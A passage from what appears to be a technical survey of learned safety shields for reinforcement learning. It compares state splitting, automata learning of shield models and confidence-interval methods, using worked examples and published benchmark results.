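Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson's parti-game algorithm (1995) is an early relative of this approach. It divides a continuous space into cells and plans as if an opponent chose among the outcomes recorded for each cell. From some cells, the agent can reach a goal whatever the opponent does. When the agent is in a cell where it can't, the algorithm splits cells on both sides of the border between the two kinds. This concentrates detail where it can change a decision. But Moore and Atkeson designed the algorithm for reaching goals rather than avoiding accidents. It assumes that an untried move will reach the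 intended cell, so a shield built on that assumption would permit every untried action.

A cautious shield blocks all the listed actions, so step 2 has no transitions to sort unless they come from a simulator, older records or a period with a weaker shield.

### Every split divides the samples

Suppose a program has 3,000 samples of an action in one abstract state, none of which ended in a fall. If it splits the state and the samples fall evenly into the parts, the upper bound on the fall rate in each part rises quickly:

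| Number of parts | Samples in each part | 95% upper bound on the fall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 63% |

Halving the range of each of ten variables produces 1,024 parts. An agent visits some states constantly and others almost never, which leaves some parts with few samples. PEARL makes this shortage worse by deleting its recorded transitions after every refinement, whereas U-Tree keeps them.

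The 0.1% for the undivided state bounds the average over the agent's past habits, so we can infer little from it about any single member unless pooling is harmless. Splitting replaces this possibly irrelevant average with the relevant numbers, but their intervals are wider. How soon to split depends on what the shield does in the meantime. If the shield uses the average, it may already be permitting a fatal action, so the program should split at the first sign of a difference between members. If it bounds over the members, it blocks the action anyway, and the program can wait until a split would change the shield's decision. With a threshold of 5%, that takes at least 59 clean samples in one of the parts.

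### Traffic lights that refine their own model

The traffic-light shield of Pranger and colleagues combines estimation and splitting in a running system. Its model describes a junction by the number of cars waiting on each of the four roads and the controller's current command, which gives green to either north–south or east–west. At each step, the shield passes the command on or changes it.

This shield minimises a long-run average cost, which combines the imbalance between the longer queue on the north–south axis and the longer queue on the east–west axis with a fixed penalty each time the shield overrules the controller. No queue length counts as a violation, so the shield has no winning region and gives no hard safety guarantee. A queue can occasionally grow very long even when the average cost is low.

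Pranger and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities with Dirichlet counts. For each state and action, the program stores a positive number α_j for every possible successor j. In the basic version, all the numbers start at 1, and the estimated probability of j is α_j divided by their sum. To let the estimates follow changes in traffic, the program multiplies all the numbers by a factor λ below 1 after each observation, then adds 1 to the number for the successor it just saw.

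In the paper's worked example, each of the four queues can shrink by one car, stay the same or grow by one, and the controller has two possible next commands, so there are 3⁴ × 2 = 162 successors. Each has an initial probability of about 0.006. With λ = 0.9, one observation raises the probability of the observed successor to 1.9/146.8, or about 0.013.

Forgetting limits how much evidence an estimate can draw on. The sum of the counts approaches 1/(1 − λ), so with λ = 0.9 the estimate rests on the equivalent of ten observations, however long the system runs. With λ = 0.3, the value in the main experiments, the sum approaches 1.43 and the latest observation alone makes up 70% of the estimate. This would be a poor choice for rare dangers. If an agent in the corridor fell once from 6 and then advanced ten times without a fall, plain counting would give a fall rate of one in eleven, but this formula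 with λ = 0.3 gives about five in a million. Forgetting never sets a probability to exactly zero, but it can bring one close enough to zero to have the same effect on a shield with a threshold.

The model has a separate cut-off for each road and treats any longer queue as if it were exactly at the cut-off. The shortest queue in the group therefore represents all of them, which gives neither an average nor a bound. Suppose the cut-off is 3 for every road, and twelve cars wait on the east road and three on each of the others. The model treats every queue as having length 3, so the imbalance is 0 instead of 9. It also predicts that the east queue may drop below the cut-off as soon as one car leaves, although ten would have to leave.

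At each update, the program looks up the longest queue observed on each road since the last update. If that length exceeds the cut-off, it becomes the new cut-off. For example, raising a cut-off from 3 to 5 splits "3 or more" into "3", "4" and "5 or more". The program never lowers a cut-off. It splits states based only on the queue lengths observed, without a statistical test or a check that the new states behave differently.

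Pranger and colleagues tested this in a traffic simulator. At a single junction, a controller switched the lights every 20 seconds. After 500 one-second steps, the share of cars arriving on the east–west road rose to 65%. All cut-offs started at 3, and after a setup period of 1,000 steps the program updated the model and recomputed the shield every 500 steps. They compared three shields, which paid 5, 7 or 9 for each intervention:

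| Cost of an intervention | Final cut-off, north | South | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 4 |

Without a shield, waiting times rose sharply once the traffic shifted. All three shields reduced them by orders of magnitude and eventually performed equally well, but those with higher penalties for intervening started late. With low cut-offs, the imbalance in the model was too small to justify the penalty, so these shields acted only after several updates. This delay is direct evidence that the coarse abstraction worsened the shield's performance and that refining it helped, at least for this penalty.

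In a second experiment, Pranger and colleagues placed shields at six junctions in a simulated part of Helsinki and blocked a section of highway. The shields again cut waiting times by orders of magnitude. In a third experiment, they gave priority to buses, which then waited less while other traffic waited longer. The controller at the single junction followed a fixed schedule, and they left controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning to future work. The results show that the shield can adapt to changing traffic, but not how it would interact with a learning agent.

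The program computed a shield quickly, in 0.22 seconds with all cut-offs at 10 and about 15 seconds with all at 30. An older method, which treats the controller as an opponent, exceeded its 900-second limit with all cut-offs at 10. Lack of data is a more serious constraint than computing time. Cut-offs of 3 give 512 abstract states, while the highest final cut-offs in the table give 16,500, which makes 33,000 combinations of state and action. At one observation per second, the 7,500 seconds up to the last recorded update would cover fewer than a quarter of these combinations even if none recurred. Pranger and colleagues acknowledge that data for individual combinations is sparse, and they start the model from known traffic densities to compensate.

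### Changing the coordinates instead

When the cells of a grid mix safe and unsafe states because they have the wrong shape, a different grid can work better than a finer one. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a point that circles a round obstacle. Every orbit that starts outside the obstacle is safe. But on a coarse square grid, each cell contains some points that lead to a cell that touches the obstacle or to one already marked unsafe, so the computation eventually marks every cell unsafe. In polar coordinates, the cells follow the orbits because the radius stays constant along each one, so no cells become unsafe beyond those that touch the obstacle.

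Changing coordinates can make the grid much smaller. For a satellite that has to avoid several obstacles, polar coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300. For a bouncing ball that a controller must keep in motion, replacing height with mechanical energy reduced the grid from 520,000 cells to 650, and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. A learner that had to estimate what happens in each cell from a million evenly spread samples would have about 2 samples per cell in the ball's original grid and about 1,500 in the smaller one.

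A bad choice of coordinates creates aliasing of its own. Energy and velocity work for the ball, but energy and height do not. A rising ball and a falling ball can have the same energy and height, so they share a cell, and the computation marks every cell unsafe.

A theorem in the same paper guarantees that a shield computed in the new coordinates is also safe in the original ones, provided the program accounts for every successor of every state in a cell. The experiments estimated the successors by sampling, which is faster but does not ensure that all of them are included, as the theorem requires. Good coordinates usually come from knowledge of the system, such as a quantity that stays constant. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues knew of no such quantity for a pole balanced on a cart, so they ran the safety computation for only three steps on a coarse grid and fitted a curve through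 the middle of the resulting safe band. When they measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve, 400 cells were enough, whereas a 400-cell grid in the original coordinates had no safe cells.

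## Can a shield's model be built from recorded traces alone?

A shield's model can be built from recorded traces through automata learning, which reconstructs finite-state machines from samples of their behaviour. Whereas splitting starts from a model that is too coarse, automata learning starts with a separate state for every recorded history, or trace, and then merges histories that seem to leave the agent in the same situation. It needs no list of positions and no known transitions. In simulations, shields computed from such models have prevented many accidents, but the agent usually has to have one accident of each kind before the model can include it.

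### Merging two histories by hand

Suppose the corridor has no slips and every episode starts at position 5. After each action, the program records only which pair the agent is in. In the first episode the agent advances twice, and in the second it advances three times and falls.

| History so far | True position (hidden from the program) | Result of advancing, after episode 1 | Result of advancing, after episode 2 |
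|---|---|---|---|
| start | 5 | {6,7} | {6,7} |
| advance | 6 | {6,7} | {6,7} |
| advance, advance | 7 | no record | hole |

After the first episode, the program tries to merge the first two histories, because advancing led to {6,7} after both. This forces a second merge, because the program assumes that the same action with the same result always leads from a given state to the same next state. The histories that follow the merged pair must therefore also be the same state. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) calls this an implied merge. Here it adds the third history to the other two, and nothing in the record contradicts this merge. The finished model has a single state in which advancing always leads to {6,7}, so the shield permits the agent to advance forever.

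After the fall, the program rebuilds the model from the longer record and tries the same merge. The first two histories still match on the next step. But merging them also requires merging a history after which advancing led to {6,7} with one after which it led to the hole, so the program rejects both merges. All three histories remain separate states, and the new shield permits two advances and blocks the third.

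Merging then prevents some further falls. Suppose the agent advances to 6, retreats to 5 and advances twice more. If the program has merged the history "advance, retreat" with the start, the shield blocks the next advance, although the agent has never fallen on this route. Without merging, the agent would have to fall once on every route to position 7, and there are infinitely many routes.

### How much agreement justifies a merge

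Waga and colleagues call their method dynamic shielding and build it on RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), an algorithm from the 1990s. RPNI works outwards from the start of the tree:

1. Arrange all recorded histories in a tree, and confirm the start as the first state of the model.
2. Take the shortest unconfirmed history that directly follows a confirmed state.
3. Try to merge it with each confirmed state in turn, including all implied merges. Accept the first merge that causes no contradiction.
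4. If every merge causes a contradiction, confirm the history as a new state. Return to step 2 until no histories are left.

A contradiction occurs when identical moves produce different observations. These observations are contradictory only if the system is deterministic once the environment's moves are visible, as Waga and colleagues assume. For the water tank, the record therefore includes the inflow and outflow at each step. In a slippery corridor, it would have to include the slip itself as well as the agent's new position.

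RPNI accepts any merge consistent with the record, which works badly when the record is short. Suppose the agent in the example once retreated from the start to position 4 and the episode ended there. Nothing follows this history in the record, so RPNI merges it with the start. After a retreat, the model then places the agent one position too far forward. If the agent advances twice from there, it is at 6 and could safely move to 7, but the shield blocks the move.

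To prevent such merges, Waga and colleagues demand positive evidence. Two histories can merge only if the record contains the same continuation after both, with the same moves and the same observations, and this continuation is longer than a threshold. If L is the maximum length of an episode and m the mean length so far, the threshold is

min(⌈L − m⌉ / m, 5)

With L = 200 and m = 20, the ratio is 9, so the cap of 5 applies and the histories must agree for at least six steps. Once the agent survives for 160 steps on average, the ratio is 0.25 and one shared step is enough. The rule for merging is therefore strict at first and looser later. Waga and colleagues leave further study of the threshold to future work. The rule resembles evidence-driven state merging, an older algorithm that von Berg and Aichernig also describe. That algorithm ranks possible merges by how much evidence supports them.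 Neither rule proves that two situations are the same, because two situations can agree for six steps and differ at the seventh.

### Untried actions count as safe

By default, Waga and colleagues model every untried action as leading to an added safe state. This lets the agent explore, but it makes the shield weaker than it may appear.

The default applies to the environment's moves as well as the agent's. If the agent has advanced from 6 a hundred times without slipping, the program has no record of where a slip leads, so the model sends the slip to the safe state and the shield permits the advance. This has the same effect as deleting the slip from the model, which a hundred trials without a slip cannot justify.

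The shield also cannot leave the extra state during an episode. The shield that Waga and colleagues define follows the agent's moves through the learned model. Once the agent makes a move that the model lacks, the shield stays in that safe state and permits everything until the episode ends. In the example, the agent could start by retreating, which it has never done before, then advance four times and fall from 7, although the program already has a record of a fall there.

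Finally, any state with an untried action is in the winning region, because the agent could choose that action. The shield therefore identifies a trap only after every action inside it has failed. If the floor at 7 were so slick that retreating also ended in the hole, the shield would keep letting the agent step onto 7 until it had fallen once by advancing and once by retreating. The two falls could happen on different routes if the program had merged those routes.

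### Safe in the limit

The safety theorem of Waga and colleagues requires the learned model to abstract the real system, meaning every sequence of moves possible in the real system is also possible in the model and produces the same observations. RPNI is certain to learn such a model if the record contains a "characteristic set", a collection of histories that covers every state and transition and distinguishes any two states that really differ.

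The record may never contain such a set, because the shield blocks some of the actions that the agent would have to take. Waga and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a weaker argument. If the agent eventually tries every action available to it, and episodes are long enough to reach every state, the record will contain a characteristic set for the part of the system that the permitted actions can reach. A shield computed from this record blocks every unsafe action, so the method is safe in the limit.

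The argument's weakness is its assumption that the agent tries every permitted action. These include fatal actions that the program has not yet linked to a known fatal action, so the argument allows any finite number of accidents. It also assumes that the environment makes every possible move, even one with a one-in-a-million chance. But real learners explore less over time. In the experiments of Tappler and colleagues, the share of random actions starts at 40% and is multiplied by 0.9999 after each episode, which leaves about 2% after 30,000 episodes.

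The argument also doesn't rule out a mistaken block that lasts forever. Suppose the program merges two situations that differ only in that advancing is fatal in one and harmless in the other. The shield then blocks "advance" in both, which prevents the only observation that could separate them, the result of advancing. If the program wrongly permits a fatal action, an accident eventually leads to a correction, but a wrong block on a harmless action may never be corrected.

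### Seven benchmarks

Waga and colleagues compared dynamic shielding with ordinary reinforcement learning and with safe padding, a method from Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening's *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020). They trained 30 controllers with each method on each of seven simulated tasks, for 100,000 to 500,000 steps per controller. They removed all randomness that the program could not observe as a move of the environment, so the tests satisfied dynamic shielding's main assumption by design.

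The program often received very little information. In CliffWalk, where the agent walks along a cliff edge, the program learned only whether each move was safe, ended in a fall or reached the goal, so it had to work out the agent's position from the moves alone. In the water tank, it could observe the flows but not the level, except when the tank was full or empty.

The table gives the mean number of training episodes with an accident or other undesired event:

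| Task | No shield | Safe padding | Dynamic shield | Change against no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,723 | 2,057 | 38 | −99.6% |
| WaterTank | 1,884 | 1,892 | 177 | −91% |
| CarRacing | 180 | 141 | 42 | −77% |
| CliffWalk | 1,493 | 1,529 | 478 | −68% |
| SideWalk | 374 | 428 | 273 | −27% |
| GridWorld | 6,996 | 7,322 | 5,623 | −20% |
| SelfDrivingCar | 6,403 | 6,455 | 5,662 | −12% |

Dynamic shielding had the lowest mean in every task. The difference of 100 episodes in SideWalk could easily be due to chance, because it is about as large as its standard error. The other differences are more than three standard errors.

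The size of the effect varies greatly, and the shields did little to make training safe in GridWorld and SelfDrivingCar. In GridWorld, where a robot must avoid walls and a second robot that moves at random, the shielded agent still collided about every 18 steps. In SelfDrivingCar, where an episode lasts at most 45 steps, it crashed about every 35 steps.

In Taxi and CarRacing, the shield's specification forbade a milder event than the one in the table. The taxi breaks down only some of the times it hits a wall, but the specification forbade hitting walls at all. The racing car counted as unsafe when it left the road permanently and kept spinning, but the specification already forbade staying off the road for consecutive steps. The program could therefore learn from near misses, which probably explains part of the improvement in these two tasks. This suggests that any shield that learns from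 traces should forbid a harmless warning sign as well as the accident.

The effect on the finished controllers was mixed. Waga and colleagues took the controller with the highest reward from each run and tested it for 30 episodes. In Taxi, the share of safe episodes rose from 0.57 without a shield to 1.00 with dynamic shielding. In GridWorld, the share fell from 0.80 to 0.73, and the mean reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07. In SideWalk, the share of safe episodes fell from 0.93 to 0.89. In the other four tasks, the share was 1.00 for all three methods. Waga and colleagues suspect that the shields in GridWorld and SideWalk blocked useful exploration because the program had generalised too far from earlier accidents.

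Merging also lengthens training. The mean increase ranged from under 5 minutes in Taxi to 154 minutes in SelfDrivingCar, where training without a shield took 14 minutes. In CarRacing, dynamic shielding added 81 minutes to a run of about two hours.

### Safe padding, which does not merge

Safe padding keeps separate counts for every observed state and action. It relies on prior knowledge instead of generalising: a rough idea of what each action does, and the ability to see whether states within a certain radius are safe. Hasanbeig and colleagues estimate the risk of an action by assuming that the agent then behaves as badly as possible for H steps. Safe padding blocks the action if this risk reaches a chosen limit. H starts at the viewing radius and shrinks to 1 as the agent visits a state more often, so the permitted area grows.

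Padding reduced failures in Hasanbeig and colleagues' own tests. On a slippery 20-by-20 grid where the agent had to cross a narrow bridge, 36.48% of 500 training episodes ended in an unsafe state without padding, and none did with it. In a version of Pacman with more than 80,000 states, padding reduced the failure rate from 52.69% to 10.77% over 20,000 episodes. However, they chose the settings for the grid with its layout and slip rate in mind. They set the limit at 82%, close to the 85% chance that a move goes as intended, and the viewing radius close to the size of the gap at the bridge. They advise more conservative values when the environment is unknown.

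When Waga and colleagues tested the method without prior knowledge of the dynamics, it was clearly better than no shield only in Taxi. One reason they give is that states are not merged, so an accident in one provides no warning about any other. The other is that the risk estimate is so pessimistic that it often leaves no permitted action, in which case the agent explores as if it had no shield. This happens in the corridor without slips. Retreating from 7 leads to 6, and with H = 2 the estimate assumes that the agent then behaves as badly as possible, advancing twice and falling. Retreating therefore gets the same risk as advancing, 100%, which leaves the program no basis for preferring the action that would save the agent.

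The comparison is somewhat unfair to safe padding, which was tested without the knowledge it was meant to use. It does show that merging can partly make up for the lack of that knowledge.

### Merging when outcomes are random

If the program can't observe the environment's moves, the same action can have different results in the same state, and a single contradiction no longer separates two histories. A statistical test has to replace it. The usual algorithm is IOAlergia, from Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*. It adds a count to every branch of the tree and compares how often each result followed each action. Suppose a result occurred f₁ times in n₁ trials after one history and f₂ times in n₂ trials after another. The two rates count as compatible if

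|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ · ln(2/ε))

The program merges two histories if they end in the same observation, pass this test for every action and result, and have successors that pass it too. If either history has no data for an action, they pass the test for that action.

The parameter ε limits only the probability of wrongly keeping two identical states apart. For a shield, the dangerous error is merging two states that differ. The parameter does not bound the probability of that error, and lowering ε makes it more likely. Mao and colleagues choose the value that best balances fit and model size, which is a sensible criterion for a model but has no direct connection with safety.

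The test also accepts large differences in fall rates. With ε = 0.05, a history with no falls in 100 advances is compatible with one that has 27 in 100. The program needs about 2,950 advances after each history to tell a fall rate of 5% from zero. Suppose one history has no falls in 1,000 advances and another has 17 in 100. The difference of 0.17 is just below the limit of 0.179, so the program merges them unless their futures differ in some other way. The merged state has a fall rate of 17 in 1,100, or 1.5%. A shield with a 5% threshold would then permit advancing after the second history, where the agent has fallen 17% of the time.

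A harmless action can prevent such a merge if its results differ between the two positions. Retreating from 6 leads to {4,5}, while retreating from 7 leads back to {6,7}. If there are no slips, eight retreats after each history are enough to fail the test and separate the positions without a fall. But the model does not contain the danger at 7 until the agent has advanced from there.

Mao and colleagues show that the learned model converges to the true one as the data grows without limit. Their proof sketch requires that every action keep being tried, but a shield blocks some actions. In their experiments, a program chose actions uniformly at random on simulated slot machines. The algorithm found 436 of one machine's 437 states from about 5,800 games, and needed about 72,000 games to find all 1,727 states of another.

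They also tested a machine that violates one of the algorithm's assumptions. It had two kinds of bar symbol that looked identical but changed the odds on the other reels. The algorithm never separated the two kinds, even with 180,000 games. In two situations where the true probability of getting three bars on the next spin was 30%, the learned models estimated it at between 3% and 9%. If three bars meant a crash, a shield with a 10% threshold would have permitted the spin.

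### Learned shields on slippery grids

Tappler and colleagues used IOAlergia to compute shields for random environments. Before learning, their program removes from the traces everything that a designer considers irrelevant to safety. In their grid worlds, it replaces the agent's coordinates with the type of terrain and a list of the neighbouring tiles that contain a pit. The program can then apply what happened on one tile to others that look the same.

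The program uses the learned model to calculate, for each action, the highest probability of avoiding a pit over the next two steps. The shield blocks an action if this probability is less than 0.95 times that of the best action. The threshold is relative, so if the best action has only a 60% probability of being safe, the shield permits any action with a probability of at least 57%.

During training, the model assumes that an untried action leaves the agent where it is. In the model, the agent can therefore repeat that action forever without danger, so the action has a safety probability of 100%. By these definitions, if the safest action the agent has tried is 90% safe, the relative threshold makes the shield block it, leaving the agent only untried actions. For the final shield, used after training, Tappler and colleagues recommend the opposite default, which counts every untried action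 as a violation.

The experiments used 24 grid worlds of three shapes and eight sizes, with 30 runs each. Every run had 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes, and the program learned a new model and shield after each round. The agent received 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a pit.

In the "zigzag" worlds, where the direct route crosses slippery tiles next to pits, the shield made almost no difference in the three smallest grids. In the fourth grid, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest grids, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. In the worlds with walls, the shield again helped only from the fourth size up. In the largest of these, agents in all 30 shielded runs had learned to reach the goal reliably after about 18,000 episodes,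 but unshielded agents had not managed this after 30,000. Accidents fell as performance rose. In the "slippery shortcuts" worlds, the shield made almost no difference at any size, perhaps because the pits were further from the best routes.

The learned models for the three smallest worlds with walls had more states than the worlds had tiles. Tappler and colleagues attribute this mainly to their abstraction. Two neighbouring tiles can have the same description, so the program can't determine which one the agent has reached, and it creates extra states to represent the different histories. Such tiles can distort the learned probabilities in the same way as the two bar symbols on the slot machine. In the largest zigzag world, the number of accidents still varied widely between shielded runs at the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suggest that some of the learned models may have lacked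 information relevant to safety.

The paper states that the method cannot enforce absolute safety, because the agent has to experience some violations to learn what is unsafe. In the experiments, falling into a pit deducts 100 points and ends the episode, so the agent can fall without lasting harm. For a real robot, the early rounds would have to take place in a simulator.

### Work since 2022

Von Berg and Aichernig added a general merging algorithm to AALpy, the open-source library that Tappler and colleagues used for IOAlergia. Users now have to supply little more than a compatibility test and a rule for ranking merges. This makes it easier to try a stricter test for shields, such as one that allows two histories to be merged only when the data rule out a large difference in risk.

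Two shielding methods from 2026 avoid merging and learn less from the traces. Brorholt and colleagues rely on a known graph. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a variant that also learns which transitions are possible, if it is given a minimum probability for them. In return, the paper's method can provide a guarantee for a model learned from finitely many samples. With too few samples, it can't construct a shield that meets the required safety probability, whereas a program that merges traces can produce a shield after the first episode, even if the record contains little.

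## How do confidence intervals keep a learned shield sound?

A confidence interval replaces the single estimate of a transition's probability with a range that contains the true probability with a stated level of confidence. If a shield keeps the agent safe for every value in every range, it also keeps the agent safe in the real environment, unless one of the ranges misses the true value.

### How often a single estimate is too low

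Suppose an action makes the agent fall 8% of the time, and a shield should block every action with a risk above 5%. A program tries the action in a simulator and divides the number of falls by the number of trials, which gives the maximum-likelihood estimate. With 10 trials, there is a 43% chance of seeing no falls, in which case the shield treats the action as harmless. With 100 trials, there is still an 18% chance that the estimate is 5% or less.

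These errors are more harmful when the agent can choose among many actions. If 20 actions each have this risk and the program tries each one 10 times, about nine of them will look harmless. The agent can then use whichever of the nine earns the most reward.

A shield that uses the upper end of a 95% interval makes far fewer such mistakes. With the tighter of the two intervals described below, it permits the action after 100 trials only if none of them ended in a fall. If the true risk is 8%, this happens with a probability of about 0.02%. However, using the interval also makes the shield unnecessarily cautious. If the true risk is only 1%, a shield with a single estimate almost always permits the action after 100 trials, while a shield with the interval permits it 37% of the time.

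### Two formulas for the interval

Suppose a program has tried action a in state s n times and reached s′ in k of those trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability lies within the following margin of the observed rate k/n, with confidence 1 − τ:

margin = √( ln(2/τ) / (2n) )

The inequality holds for averages of any quantity with known limits, so the margin is equally wide for common and rare transitions. The Clopper–Pearson interval instead uses the exact probabilities of counting yes-or-no outcomes. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer occurrences would have a probability of τ/2, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would. In terms of the inverse of the beta distribution function, the two ends are

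lower = Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper = Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, n − k)

If the transition never occurred, the lower end is 0 and the upper end simplifies to 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n). For 100 trials and two-sided 95% confidence, the formulas give:

| Occurrences in 100 trials | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 13.6% | 0 to 3.6% |
| 1 | 0 to 14.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 10 | 0 to 23.6% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
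| 50 | 36.4% to 63.6% | 39.8% to 60.2% |

Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding intervals are similar in width for a transition that occurs half the time, but Hoeffding's is much wider for rare transitions, and accidents are usually rare. If a program never sees a fall, it needs 368 trials to bring the interval's upper end down to 1% with Clopper–Pearson and more than 18,000 with Hoeffding.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Edwin Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, uses the Clopper–Pearson interval. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and refer to *What Are the Odds?* (2024) for tighter alternatives. Both formulas assume that the number of trials doesn't depend on their results. A program that repeatedly checks its intervals as data arrives needs a stricter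 kind, such as those in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

### Sharing the confidence over all transitions

A shield depends on many intervals. If each of 100 intervals has a 5% chance of missing the true value, several of them probably do. Both papers therefore divide the permitted chance of error among the transitions. If there are ψ transitions and each interval has at most a probability τ of missing, the probability that at least one misses is at most ψτ. This holds even if the errors are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

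In the slippery corridor, a model with a separate state for each position has 23 transitions: one for each of the eight retreats, two for each advance from 0 to 6, and one for the advance from 7. For 95% confidence in the whole model, each interval may have a 5%/23, or about 0.2%, chance of missing the true probability. After 100 advances from 6 without a slip, this stricter requirement raises the upper bound on the probability of slipping there from 3.6% to 6.6% with Clopper–Pearson, and from 13.6% to 18.5% with Hoeffding.

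The number of trials needed rises slowly with the size of the model, because the number of transitions enters both formulas through a logarithm. One test environment in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is a grid with 225 states and five actions. If nobody knows which transitions are possible, there are 225 × 225 × 5 candidates, about 253,000. A program that divides its allowed chance of error among all of them needs 315 trials of each action in each state to bring the upper end of the interval for an unseen outcome down to 5%. It would need 72 if there were only one transition.

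### Transitions that never appeared in the data

The upper end of a confidence interval stays above 0 however many trials pass without an accident. Without further knowledge, the shield would therefore have to allow for a small chance of jumping from any state straight to an accident, and these chances add up over a long run.

One solution is to assume that the graph of possible transitions is known, as Brorholt and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues both do. In the experiments by Galesloot and colleagues, every transition on the graph keeps a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and all others have a probability of exactly 0.

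The other solution requires a known minimum probability for any possible transition. If the minimum is 1%, 299 trials without a particular transition rule it out at 95% confidence. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use a test that rules out all unseen transitions of an action together. They add up the lower bounds of the confidence intervals for the transitions that did occur. If the sum exceeds 99%, less than 1% remains, which is too little for another transition.

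This test needs more data than the simple rule. If an action has had only one outcome so far, the test takes 368 trials. If the action has two equally likely outcomes, the test takes more than 38,000, because the sum falls short of 100% by the uncertainty in both intervals.

The minimum probability is an assumption that the data cannot confirm. If the designer assumes a minimum of 1% but the floor at 6 makes the agent slip once in a thousand steps, the agent has a 69% chance of completing 368 advances without a slip. If that happened, the program would delete a transition that exists.

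### Planning against the worst probabilities

An interval MDP gives a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability instead of an exact value. A robust MDP is more general and has, for each state s and action a, a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state. Computing a shield from either means solving a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary picks the allowed distribution that is worst for the agent.

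Write β(s) for the lowest risk of an eventual violation that the agent can guarantee from s against this adversary. It satisfies

β(s) = 1 if s is a violation, and otherwise

β(s) = min over actions a of [ max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ_{s′} μ(s′) · β(s′) ]

The right-hand side is the worst-case Bellman operator, which takes an inner maximum where the ordinary Bellman operator uses a single known distribution. A program can approximate β by applying the operator repeatedly. It can stop before reaching the exact solution and still have an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk, provided that the operator no longer raises β in any state.

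With intervals, the inner maximum is easy to compute. The program gives each successor its lower bound, then hands out the remaining probability to the riskiest successors first, up to their upper bounds. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes:

| Risk after the outcome | Interval | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (accident) | 0 to 4% | 4% |
| 20% | 5% to 30% | 30% |
| 0 | 60% to 90% | 66% |

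The lower bounds use up 65% of the probability. Of the remaining 35%, the accident gets 4%, the second outcome gets 25% and the safe outcome gets 6%. The action's worst-case risk is 4% + 30% × 20% = 10%.

The adversary may choose the probabilities for each state and action separately. This keeps the computation fast but ignores connections between the probabilities. Even if a designer knows that the corridor is equally slippery everywhere, the adversary can combine the highest slip rate at one position with the lowest at another. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general if the sets depend on one another, so no fast exact method is known.

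### A budget for violations

A low β(s) shows only that the agent could stay safe if it acted to avoid violations. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits the risk a learning agent actually takes by giving it a violation budget, which is how much probability of violating the specification it is still allowed. The budget starts at p, the total risk the designer permits, and the shield can exist only if β is no higher than p in the starting state.

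At each step, the agent chooses a probability distribution over its actions, and also a budget v(s′) for every state it might reach next. The shield permits this choice under two conditions:

- Each v(s′) is at least β(s′), so the agent can always stay within its new budget.
- The expected next budget, under the worst distributions in the sets, is no higher than the current budget.

The budget is always 1 after a violation, because β is 1 there. The budget starts at p and cannot rise on average, so the probability of ever reaching a violation is at most p.

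In the corridor, suppose p is 5% and the confidence interval for the probability of slipping at 6 has an upper end of 3%. If the agent advances from 6 and keeps a budget of v for position 7, the worst-case expected budget is 3% × 1 + 97% × v. This must not exceed 5%, so v can be at most about 2.1%. If the agent reaches 7 and retreats to 6, it still has 2.1%, but advancing again with certainty requires at least 3%. It can instead advance with a probability of up to 69%. Using the full 69% exhausts the budget, and the agent can then only retreat.

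A shield that applied the 5% threshold separately at each step would permit all of these advances. If the true slip rate were 3%, an agent that went back and forth between 6 and 7 would have a 46% chance of falling within 20 advances.

### What the safety theorem assumes

The paper's soundness theorem applies to environments with unknown probabilities. If the true probabilities of moving between abstract states lie in the learned sets, every policy that keeps to the budgets satisfies the specification with probability at least 1 − p in the real environment. This holds because such a policy is safe against every choice the adversary can make, and the true probabilities are one of those choices.

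The theorem therefore guarantees a violation risk of at most p only if the learned sets contain the true probabilities, which they do with a confidence of 1 − ψτ. With 95% confidence and p = 5%, the overall chance of a violation in a run can be as high as 9.75%, because the theorem gives no limit when the sets miss the true probabilities.

The theorem also requires that the true abstract probabilities exist, so the states grouped into each abstract state must have the same label and available actions, and must meet the condition that makes pooling their samples harmless. The pair {6,7} is aliased and fails the pooling condition, so more data would only narrow its interval around the wrong number.

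Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy under the shield comes close in reward to the best safe policy in the real environment. This theorem needs an additional condition on the abstraction, called conditional determinism, which requires the sequence of abstract states and actions so far to determine the exact concrete state. On a slippery floor, the pairs fail this condition too, because an agent that starts at 5 and advances may be on 6 or on 7, and the sequence contains {6,7} in both cases.

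For rewards between −Z and Z, and a discount factor γ by which each further step of delay reduces a reward's value, the loss is at most 2Zε/(1 − γ), where

ε = min over T of [ b + γ^T + (T·d + Δ) / (κ + T·d + Δ) ]

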